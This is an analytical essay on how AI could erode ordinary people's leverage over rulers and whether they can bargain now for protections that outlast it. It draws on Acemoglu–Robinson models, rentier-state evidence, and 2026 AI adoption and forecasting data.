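# Securing lasting political protections before AI reduces rulers' need for people

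## What gives ordinary people leverage over rulers

Every government depends on many people to grow food, make goods, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff the offices that carry out its decisions. These people can refuse, and their leverage is how much they can harm rulers by withdrawing their work, taxes, military service or obedience. "Rulers" here includes elected governments as well as dictators, since both need the same things done.

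Artificial intelligence (AI) may reduce rulers' need for people. If machines do most of the work in the economy, the army and the civil service, a government loses less by angering its population. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) both set out this worry at length. The first is a paper on how people could lose influence without any machine revolt, and the second is a series of essays on what happens to the incentives of states and companies. If the change comes in steps, there will be a transition period in which AI has replaced some of what rulers need from people, but not enough for rulers to ignore them. People could still bargain during that period, and they might bargain for protections that last after their bargaining power has gone.

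### What rulers need from people

The most familiar of these needs is production. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a large enough strike stops a large part of the economy. Employers lose money within days and start pressing the government to settle. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that democracy spread in Europe partly because elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power when riots and strikes threatened their safety and interrupted industrial production.

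Tax revenue also gives people leverage, though it works more slowly. A state that lives by taxing its citizens gets richer when they earn more, which gives it a selfish reason to build schools and roads, run honest courts and leave people free enough to start businesses. Drago and Laine attribute much of the modern state's good behaviour to this incentive. Open tax revolts are rare, but people can hide income, work less or move abroad. Kulveit and colleagues add that tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance. If a government had to collect every payment by force, it would spend much of the revenue on enforcement.

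Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that mistreats the population risks turning its own forces against it. Those forces can remove the government, stand aside while somebody else does, or refuse a particular order, as a unit or one by one. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. How much leverage this gives ordinary people has varied with the weapons of the day. Drago and Laine retell an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper on competition between states: bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite of charioteers, whereas iron could arm a significant part of the population, and power and wealth spread out once infantry armies took over.

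Rulers depend on officials as well as soldiers. Officials assess taxes, keep registers and decide how strictly to apply rules. They can resign, leak or work slowly, and a decree has no effect if nobody carries it out. Large projects also need large staffs. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and argues that anyone attempting something on that scale has so far had to convince a workforce that the aim is at least acceptable. Most of those 130,000 did not know what they were building, which makes the example awkward, but the general point still seems right.

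People have this leverage only when many of them together refuse to work or serve, because a government can manage without any one worker, conscript or clerk. Refusing together requires organisation, which rulers work hard to prevent.

### Power in fact and power in law

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from formal rules, such as the laws that let citizens vote a government out. De facto power comes from a group's ability to act regardless of the rules, through its wealth, weapons or capacity to organise. Dockworkers who can close a port by staying at home have de facto power, even in a country that bans strikes.

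People exercise de facto power when they withdraw work, taxes, military service or obedience. Many of the protections they might win with it, such as a constitutional right or a legal veto, are de jure. The relationship between de facto and de jure power therefore matters, and Acemoglu and Robinson built a model to study it.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a small landowning elite and a large body of workers. In every period the two sides contest control, and the winner decides whether wages are competitive or held down by force, and whether the next period will be democratic. Democracy gives the workers an advantage in the contest. The elite can offset it by spending more on lobbying, bribery or paramilitaries, and has good reason to because democracy threatens its future income. In the simplest version of the model, the extra spending offsets the workers' advantage completely, so repression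 of labour is exactly as likely under democracy as under dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson treat this result as a special case. If democracy also limits how the elite can use its money and paramilitaries, the spending offsets only part of the advantage, and a society that is democratic today is more likely to be democratic tomorrow. If democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, it may become permanent.

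The model is meant mostly to describe the history of the Americas. Latin American states abolished one form of forced labour after another (Bolivia ended the last official one in 1952), yet local landowners kept dominating politics and holding down wages by other means. The model should be applied to AI with care, because its landowners repress workers to get cheap labour, and an elite that needed no labour would lose that motive. Such an elite would still want to avoid paying for everyone else's schools and pensions.

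### Oil states and the comparison with AI

A government funded by oil is the closest existing thing to a government that does not need its people. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a resource like oil rather than from taxing what its citizens produce. The theory is that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

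The evidence for this is substantial but contested. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, describes two decades of scholarship linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth, including a 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross with almost 4,000 citations. According to a Brookings review, Ross later found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil-rich developing countries were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. Until 1980, however, the two groups had looked much alike, so oil alone cannot explain the difference. Latin America is also an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

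Oil autocracies also differ in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman used the money to expand public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened each ruler felt, arguing that a ruler who faced a credible danger of revolt bought the population off. If they are right, people can keep some leverage over a state that does not need their taxes, as long as they can still endanger it.

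Kulveit and colleagues apply the comparison to AI, taking the state's needs in turn. If AI systems produce much of a country's output, the treasury depends more on the profits from those systems and less on citizens' skills. If software does the surveillance and autonomous weapons do the fighting, fewer people in the chain of command can refuse an order. If AI drafts the laws and decides the cases, officials have less discretion. Strikes lose force because employers can use AI instead. Part of this is already visible. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

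They also see a problem with the most obvious remedy, which is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the state for it while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, so leverage would shift from the people to the state.

Drago and Laine call their version the "intelligence curse", in which powerful actors that earn their money from general-purpose AI lose the incentive to invest in people. They expect it to be worse than the oil version. Oil can run out, which gives a sensible ruler some reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. An oil state also still needs people to manage the wells, staff the ministries and protect the ruler, whereas AI and robots could in time take over that work too. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate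 taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived if taxes on AI companies and their corporate customers grew towards the Saudi share. The measure is rough, since an ordinary change in tax rates could also move it.

Both works argue mainly from incentives and analogy. Oil states differ from other states mostly in where their money comes from, and they still need soldiers and clerks, so their record is evidence about losing only one kind of leverage. It could understate the effect of losing several kinds at once. It could also overstate the effect, because many oil states had weak institutions before they had oil, and a long-established democracy might respond differently.

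Norway is the standard counterexample. Drago and Laine count it among the rentier states, with about 30% of state revenue coming from oil, but it is a stable democracy with one of the highest living standards in the world and a public fund that invests the oil money for the population. The usual explanation is that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry, notes that it had by then been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, working courts and an attentive press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put protections in place early. However, Norway still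 gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and still needs Norwegians to do most of its work. Its institutions have survived only a partial loss of one kind of leverage, much less than the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Can people exchange leverage for lasting protection?

If people have leverage now and may have much less later, it makes sense to use it now. A population that can still stop production and refuse to fight could demand constitutional rights, shares in AI companies, a say over the computers that run AI, or treaties that bind its government. But rulers would have to honour the bargain at a time when they had both a motive and the ability to break it. This is known as the commitment problem, and it leaves open whether people can use their leverage now to secure protections that will last after it is gone.

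Some of the evidence suggests that rights can outlast the leverage that won them. In its background to the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described institutions as "almost by definition persistent", though it allowed that they sometimes change. People who hold rights can use them to defend those rights. 80,000 Hours lists the electorate, civil society and the media among those who hold power in a democracy today, and expects them to try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Even *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that cultures, governments and institutions have a great deal of inertia. Norway fits this view, and so does the version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model in which a strong enough democracy becomes permanent. But the view lacks a settled account of why institutions last. *Persistence and Change of Institutions* points out that correlations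 between conditions centuries ago and institutions today are consistent with persistence but do not reveal the mechanism. If past institutions lasted because rulers kept needing people, their long life is little guide to a world in which rulers no longer need them.

Those who expect rights to erode believe that rights depend on rulers needing their people. Carvalho argues that once elites no longer depend on workers, they will have reason to unwind the reforms of the twentieth century, including public education, pensions and unemployment insurance. He doubts that moral commitment would stop them, because AI would let the rich live almost entirely apart from everyone else, though he presents this as an extreme scenario and not a forecast. Drago and Laine argue that autocrats who grant concessions under threat of revolt can always go back to repression, and that AI would help them spot the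 next revolt early. Rights could also erode while remaining in law. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that still holds elections, but where voters can't influence the decisions that matter and the government loses little by withdrawing civil liberties. The evidence for this view is also incomplete, because no government has yet been able to do without its people's work, taxes, soldiers and officials all at once.

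## How long leverage lasts while automation is partial

People can trade leverage for protection only while they still have leverage, so it matters how fast AI erodes it. A simple measure of leverage in production is the share of a country's output that would be lost if every worker stopped at once. Real strikes are far smaller, but this share is the most output a ruler could lose if people refused to work.

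### Output without workers

Economists use a production function to describe how much an economy makes from given amounts of machinery and human work. A standard one is:

Y = [0.5K^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of machinery (including AI systems) and L is the amount of human work. The two 0.5s give machines and people equal weight. r sets how easily machines can replace people. At its highest value, 1, a unit of machinery fully replaces a unit of work, and as r falls, output depends more on having both. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) and is higher when replacement is easier.

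The share of output lost in a total stoppage depends heavily on r, as some illustrative numbers show. With human work fixed at L = 1 and machines that substitute easily for it (r = 0.5), the economy at K = 1 produces 1 unit with its workers and 0.25 without them, so a total stoppage cuts output by 75%. At K = 9 it produces 4 units with them and 2.25 without, a loss of 44%. At K = 100 the figures are 30.25 and 25, a loss of 17%. If machines are poor substitutes (r = −1), output without workers is zero however many machines there are, so the loss stays at 100%.

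When r is above 0, meaning an elasticity of substitution above 1, machines can produce something by themselves, and adding more of them makes the workers' contribution a smaller part of the total. When r is 0 or below, machines alone produce nothing, like lorries without drivers.

Estimates from past data put the elasticity in most rich economies close to 1 or below it. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, fitted the same type of function to US figures for 1954 to 2019 and estimated an elasticity of 0.92. For eleven other industrialised countries together they estimated 0.72, with a margin of error that extends above 1. Earlier studies that they cite range from 0.5 to 1.5. Even at 1.5, a total stoppage would cut output by 88% at K = 1, 69% at K = 9 and 44% at K = 100. The illustrative case of r = 0.5 is an elasticity of 2, so it assumes easier substitution than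 any of these studies found.

That is only a weak reason to doubt that leverage will fall quickly, because the estimates come from decades in which machines needed people to run them. Nobody can use data on those machines to work out the elasticity for an AI system that can do the running itself.

The formula also assumes a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, but automation usually means that machines take over tasks people used to do. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) uses a version that adds the share of tasks done by machines. If machines and people are poor substitutes, a total work stoppage halts all output until machines do every task, after which it has no effect. Leverage could then look undiminished for years and disappear suddenly. The loss would be less abrupt in a real economy, which can manage without some tasks.

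### Bottlenecks can raise leverage for a time

When machines are poor substitutes for people, adding more of them makes human work the scarce input. With r = −1, increasing the quantity of machines, K, from 1 to 100 raises output from 1 unit to only 1.98, and output can never pass 2 because the number of people is fixed. If an hour's pay equals what an extra hour of work adds to output, labour's share of output rises from 50% to 99% over the same range.

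Partial strikes also become more damaging. The illustrative table below compares a total stoppage with a strike by one worker in ten.

| Machines (K) | Output lost, r = 0.5: all stop | Output lost, r = 0.5: one in ten stops | Output lost, r = −1: all stop | Output lost, r = −1: one in ten stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 9 | 44% | 3% | 100% | 9% |
| 100 | 17% | 1% | 100% | 10% |

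If AI ran a port's cranes, lorries and paperwork, but the law still required a human inspector to release each ship, fifty inspectors could close a port that once took thousands of dockworkers to close. A small group could have similar leverage wherever AI does most of a job but a person has to check it, repair it or take legal responsibility for it.

Only the fifty inspectors have this kind of leverage, not the dockworkers they outlasted, and a government can buy off fifty people cheaply without conceding anything to the rest of the population. Employers also have the strongest reason to automate whichever task is holding up all the others. This leverage could still give people more time to secure protections, especially if the remaining workers bargained for everyone, but those workers might well prefer to bargain for themselves.

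### When rulers can bear the cost of refusal

Rulers can start ignoring people long before people are useless to them. People lose their leverage over a ruler once refusing their demands would hurt the ruler less than giving in.

In the easy-substitution case, the economy at K = 4 produces 2.25 units with its workers and 1 unit without them. A total stoppage would still destroy 56% of output, but the remaining 1 unit is as much as the whole economy produced at K = 1 with everybody working. A ruler who could live with that earlier level of output could wait out the strike, so workers may have less leverage than the 56% loss suggests. At K = 100, the machines alone would produce 25 times as much as that earlier economy.

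The outcome also depends on how long each side can hold out. Strikers lose their wages and have to live on savings, while a ruler who owns or taxes the machines still has an income, so the ruler may be able to hold out longer despite a large loss. But a government with a hostile neighbour can't give up half its output for long, and an elected one may not survive even a small recession. The point at which a ruler gives in therefore differs between countries at the same level of automation, and can't be calculated from the formula. A ruler who expects strikes to keep getting less damaging also has a reason to stall.

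### Production, taxes, force and administration

The formula covers only production. Rulers also need revenue, soldiers and police, and officials, and AI could take over each of these at a different speed.

Tax revenue may lag behind production. Wossnig notes that taxes take about a third of the cost of employing a worker in the OECD. When software does the same job, the money becomes company profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less. A government partway through automation could therefore run short of money and become more dependent on the workers who still have jobs, until it finds a way to tax AI instead.

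How soon a government can replace the taxes workers pay depends on who owns the AI. Wossnig's model compares a country that owns its AI systems, such as the US, with one that rents them from abroad, such as the UK. In the UK, the profits leave the country as licence fees. Corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on AI usage largely miss these profits, and only a levy on revenue earned in the country or on cross-border payments reaches them. They are about an eighth of output in the model's cautious version, and a quarter or more if AI companies gain pricing power. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the US government could replace its workers' taxes sooner than the British government could. British taxpayers might therefore keep their leverage for longer, though their state would be poorer.

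A country has far fewer soldiers and police than other workers, so a ruler might automate most military and police work while farms and hospitals still depended on people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, described one such scenario to 80,000 Hours, in which a head of state deploys AI systems loyal to him personally across the army and government, and later cancels an election.

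If the police and army were automated before the economy, workers could still stop production, but few would dare to strike. The government could arrest the organisers and force others back to work without worrying that its police might refuse. If the economy were automated first, the government would still need to keep its human soldiers content. It could do this by paying them well and neglecting everyone else, unless the soldiers sided with their families and neighbours.

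Administrators could be the first to lose their leverage, because so much of their work is reading, writing and applying rules, but the ruler would still need people to produce and fight. This loss might also be the least visible of the four, because offices can shrink through retirement without dismissals.

A ruler does not have to wait until all four needs can be met without people. Control over force may be enough to suppress refusal elsewhere, and plentiful revenue may be enough to buy a loyal army. The length of the transition could therefore depend on how soon a ruler can meet one need without people and use that advantage against those who still supply the others.

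### Where things stand in late 2026

US employers use about as much human work as they did a year ago. Hours worked in businesses outside farming rose 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour rose 2.1%, close to its long-run average. However, workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau plans to publish a revision of this preliminary figure on 8 December.

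That fall began decades ago, and AI did not cause most of it. Autor and Kausik put the US labour share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019, and they list globalisation, weaker unions and technology among the explanations. They also show that wages can rise while labour's share falls, because a smaller share of a much larger output can still be more money. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes competitive markets, and they expect the opposite if companies gain their larger share through market power. If the result also holds for AI, people could grow richer while their leverage declined, which would make the decline easy to miss.

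Labour's share of output can understate workers' leverage. In the illustrative case with r = 0.5 and K = 9, workers would receive 25% of output but could reduce it by 44% by stopping work.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely depending on the question asked. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, with rates of about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that the national figure was 22% by the end of July. The rate is higher among large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October.

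Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) finds that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Census series is more useful for tracking change, but its wording has changed twice. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, so earlier figures can't be compared with later ones. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which may affect the answers again.

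Firms can also use AI without replacing many people with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, finds that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer parts of the business. Tran reports that only 2% of employers in a February Census survey had cut jobs because of AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. In the St. Louis Fed's regional survey, *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, most firms expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the coming year.

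Young workers may be an exception. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, employers may be starting by hiring fewer beginners, who have little leverage anyway.

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on employment. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks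 can't reliably measure anything longer, and a correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly software work, with clear goals and tests of success, and a system that fails half the time can't replace a tax inspector or a soldier.

Governments publish much less about automation in armies and police forces. Russia and Ukraine have both used enormous numbers of drones since 2022, but have still had to find hundreds of thousands of soldiers. In research Carvalho cites, Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition systems after unrest. These systems help identify protesters, but police officers still have to arrest them. In both cases, machines have made each soldier or officer more effective without making them unnecessary. That already reduces leverage somewhat, since a ruler who needs fewer loyal officers can be choosier about them.

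### What fast and slow forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project forecasts faster AI progress than many other groups. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If, for illustration, that length was 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling at this pace, it would reach a person's working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. Systems would still complete tasks of that length only half the time. At the seven-month doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would reach that level in the spring of 2030.

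The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, who expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

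On the fast view, office workers could lose much of their leverage within two to five years, with perhaps one US presidential election in that time. On the slow view, they would have more than twenty years and about six such elections. The two groups disagree less than these numbers suggest, because they are forecasting different things. A system that can complete year-long software tasks half the time would still fall well short of the institute's definition.

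Employers may also take time to start using AI for work it can do. If AI adoption kept rising at the rate the Census Bureau measured in the first seven months of 2026, every US business would be using it in some way by about 2037. This is only a rough indication of the delay, because new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate and a business that uses AI may still need all its staff. But it suggests that workers in production would keep some leverage for several years even if the fast forecast were right about what AI will be able to do. An army or a ministry could adopt AI faster than the average business if its ruler wanted it to.

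Neither forecast covers much physical work. The institute's definition and METR's tasks leave out farmers, electricians and infantry, who could remain necessary long after AI had taken over most office work. But a ruler could become able to withstand people's refusal to cooperate years before AI matched humans at everything, so 2050 is not a safe deadline even for those who trust the slower forecast. People would lose little by bargaining early if progress turned out to be slow, though they would have to write protections against systems that nobody had yet seen.

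## Why promises made under pressure may not outlast it

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used the commitment problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. Handing out money would have been cheaper for the elites, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it would not have calmed the unrest, because the poor knew the payments would stop when the unrest did.

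### How the vote makes a promise believable

The model has a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that can overthrow it. In any given period, there is a probability q that the poor are well organised and a revolt would leave them much better off, even though it would destroy part of the country's wealth. Otherwise, a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one.

In each period the elite sees whether there is a threat of revolt, then decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it sets taxes itself. The poor then decide whether to revolt. In quiet periods the elite pays the poor nothing, because nothing forces it to. When there is a threat, it prefers payments to democracy, because it can stop the payments later, whereas a poor majority with the vote would tax it in every period. The elite therefore extends the vote only if payments would not prevent a revolt.

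For example, suppose payments are worth 10 to the poor in each period they receive them, and a revolt is worth 60 in total. Suppose also that 10 in the next period is worth only 9 to them today (a discount factor of 0.9). A payment of 10 in every future period is then worth 90 today, and payments made only when a threat recurs are worth 90q. Including the 10 paid now, the elite's promise is worth 10 + 90q. If q = 0.5, the promise is worth 55, so the poor do better by revolting. The promise is good enough only if q is above about 0.56. The vote secures 10 in every period, which is worth 100, so it prevents the revolt.

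The model has the odd implication that people who can often threaten revolt are less likely to win the vote. They can force the elite to keep paying them, so they can believe its promise to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, built a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

In the lecture notes *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) describes democratisation as turning temporary de facto power into more durable de jure power. People would be trying to do the same in the transition to AI.

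### What the vote is worth if rulers can repeal it

The 2000 paper assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this in a footnote, saying that excluding people again is relatively costly once they have the vote and have formed parties. But France took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after introducing universal male suffrage, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

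Suppose that rulers repeal the institution with probability p in each period, after which it pays nothing. Its value falls from 100 to:

10 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

| Chance of repeal each period | Value of the institution | Better than a revolt worth 60? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Yes |
| 2% | 85 | Yes |
| 5% | 69 | Yes |
| 7.4% | 60 | About equal |
| 10% | 53 | No |
| 20% | 36 | No |

People should therefore accept the institution only if the chance of repeal is below about 7.4% a period. At that rate, the chance of repeal within ten periods is 54%.

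The chance of repeal would probably change during a transition to AI. It might be low while people could still strike or refuse to serve, then rise steeply. In the extreme case, an institution is perfectly safe while people have this leverage and disappears as soon as they lose it. The institution would then have to last nine periods to be worth more than 60. If a period is a year, an institution that lasted five years would be worth 41, and one that lasted twenty would be worth 88. The fast forecasts for office work discussed earlier gave two to five years, and the slow ones more than twenty.

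As the transition period closes and threats become rarer, the elite's promise of payments loses value, falling from 55 at q = 0.5 to 10 at q = 0, so people have more reason to insist on an institution. But repeal also becomes more likely, because they will be less able to defend the institution later.

The alternative to an institution may also be worth less than 60. The model assumes that after a revolt the poor keep what they have taken. If the revolt put a few new leaders in charge of the AI systems, those leaders would have the same motive and ability to stop sharing as the rulers they replaced.

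### How elites work around formal rights

A right can stay in force and still lose most of its value. In the simplest version of the earlier landowner model, the elite spends enough to cancel the workers' advantage under democracy. Suppose democracy gives workers 20 extra units of political power, the elite has ten members, and one unit of money buys two units of power. If each member spends one unit more than under dictatorship, the elite gains 20 units of power and restores the earlier balance. The elite spends this much because each member keeps spending until another unit of money would cost more than it is likely to gain, and that point comes at the same balance of power under either system.

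In the version of that model that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2008, giving citizens a larger democratic advantage can make elite control more likely. The elite then has more to lose, so it spends more now to avoid democracy later. A protection that fell short of making democracy permanent could therefore provoke more resistance than it could withstand.

According to Acemoglu, the elite are more likely to win when they gain more from being in control, have fewer members to organise, and get more power for each unit of money. AI could plausibly bring about all three. Control of the government would be worth more if most income came from AI systems. A handful of companies can organise more easily than thousands of landowners, and each would keep a larger share of the gains from its lobbying. AI could also make persuasion and surveillance cheaper. But AI would weaken the landowners' original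 motive, which was cheap labour.

When political rules are harder to change than economic ones, the model can produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic policy favours the elite. Acemoglu's example is village government in the Indian state of Maharashtra, studied by Anderson, François and Kotwal in 2011. Elections there involve very little fraud or coercion, and most citizens believe the democratic process works. Yet landowners from the leading caste, the Marathas, dominate politics. Wages are lower in the villages they control, although the farmland there is more productive. Making elections impossible to abolish would not help these villagers much.

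The model implies that a reform is more likely to last if it changes de facto power along with formal rights. A reform could limit how the elite uses its money, or make economic changes that are hard to reverse, so that the elite has less to gain from regaining control. Acemoglu cites England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament met regularly and controlled the public finances, while the Crown lost its power to grant monopolies. In a transition to AI, this would mean seeking ownership or control of AI systems as well as legal rights.

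### When elites use force instead

An elite can also repress people instead of making concessions. Acemoglu adds this option to the franchise model. The elite compares its losses from cracking down each time a threat appears with its losses from living under democracy permanently.

If democracy would cost the elite 10 a period, or 100 in total, the most it will spend on a crackdown depends on how often it expects to need one. If half of all periods bring a threat, it will repress as long as each crackdown costs less than about 18. If one period in ten brings a threat, it will pay up to 53. If it expects no further threat, it will pay up to 100, because it would need only one successful crackdown. These figures are illustrative, but they follow the model's condition for repression. Rarer threats therefore make people insist more on an institution, but they also make the elite more willing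 to repress. If AI made crackdowns cheaper, the elite would be more willing still.

Elites can also concede democracy and overthrow it later. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup because it redistributes their wealth. The motive is stronger in very unequal countries, where the rich lose more to redistribution, and such countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship. AI could greatly increase inequality if a small group owned most of the systems.

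People could ask for less, since rulers have less reason to remove a smaller protection. But a smaller protection is also worth less to the people it protects. If it gave them 7 a period instead of 10, people would prefer it to a revolt worth 60 only if the chance of repeal was below about 1.9% a period. They would have to be confident that asking for less made repeal much less likely.

The historical record only partly supports the coup model. Haggard and Kaufman find in *Inequality and Regime Change* that conflict between elites and the masses over distribution drove less than a third of returns to authoritarian rule. Even a protection that rulers could easily afford might therefore fall to an ambitious general or a president who refuses to leave office. Distributive conflict could cause a larger share of these returns if AI concentrated income much further.

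### Bargaining while power is shifting

Political scientists have studied the same problem in relations between states. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state may attack a rising one even when both would prefer a peaceful deal, because the rising state can't commit itself not to use its future strength. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that fighting becomes likely when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side can't compensate the declining side in advance. In the transition to AI, rulers are the rising side and ordinary people the declining one. The people's "attack" could be a general strike or mass refusal to serve, as well as a revolution.

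Whether a peaceful bargain is possible depends on how fast the value of a revolt falls. In the earlier example, a revolt is worth 60 today, and rulers can pay at most 10 in any period. Rulers can't commit to future payments, but people can expect them to pay just enough to prevent a revolt in the next period. If a revolt will be worth only 20 by then, waiting is worth at most 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so people do better to revolt now, even though a revolt destroys wealth that both sides could have shared. If a revolt will still be worth 57, waiting is worth up to 61, and people can accept the payment. A peaceful bargain is possible as long as the value of a revolt falls by no more than about 7.4% a period. The same limit applies to the chance of repeal, because both reduce expected future payments in the same way.

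A slower decline avoids conflict but doesn't protect people. If the value of revolt falls by 5% a period, rulers can keep people just satisfied by paying 8.7 in the first period and slightly less each period after that. After twenty periods, the payment is down to 3.1. Revolt never becomes clearly worthwhile, yet people lose most of what they had. This assumes that rulers make the offers and never pay more than they must. People might do much better if they could agree on a demand of their own, but they would have to make it while rulers still had reason to fear revolt.

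The same arithmetic gives rulers a reason to stall. With q = 0.5, a promise of payments is worth 55 and can't prevent a revolt worth 60, so the elite has to offer the vote. If it can delay, even for one period, until a revolt is worth only 50, payments are enough and it never has to offer the vote. A government can produce the same effect without planning to, by setting up a commission, paying some temporary support and leaving the hard decision to its successor.

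*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the main result of the original franchise model, which did not handle delay correctly. Acemoglu's lecture notes give a version in which the elite sometimes withholds the vote and risks a revolt. People may accept payments today if they expect to get the vote at the next crisis. With q = 0.5, that expectation is worth about 92, far more than a revolt. But the elite will be tempted to delay again when the next crisis comes, so people can't rely on getting the vote then. In the middle range of the model, the elite therefore extends the vote in some crises and not in others, and people sometimes revolt.

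A promise to grant the vote next time works only if there is likely to be a next time. In the illustrative example, the promise is no longer enough once threats occur in fewer than one period in nine. If people understood that their leverage was nearly gone, they would refuse to wait, and the elite would have to concede immediately or use force. Otherwise, they might accept the delay and lose their last opportunity.

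Rulers may also be able to wait out a crisis. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) presents a model in which people are willing to revolt only after a sharp drop in living standards, and lose that willingness as they get used to being poorer. Using findings from happiness research, Ova estimates that the opportunity for revolt lasts about four to nine years. Ova notes that the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 came within about five years of the shocks that set them off, but four successful revolutions are weak evidence because they leave out the shocks that produced none. If the estimate is roughly right, a ruler could stall until people are no longer willing to revolt, even without help from AI.

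Stalling is still risky for rulers. In the franchise model, the elite loses everything in a revolt, so even a small chance of one may justify an early concession. Elected politicians also risk losing to an opposition party that offers the protection they are putting off.

### If the threat never returns

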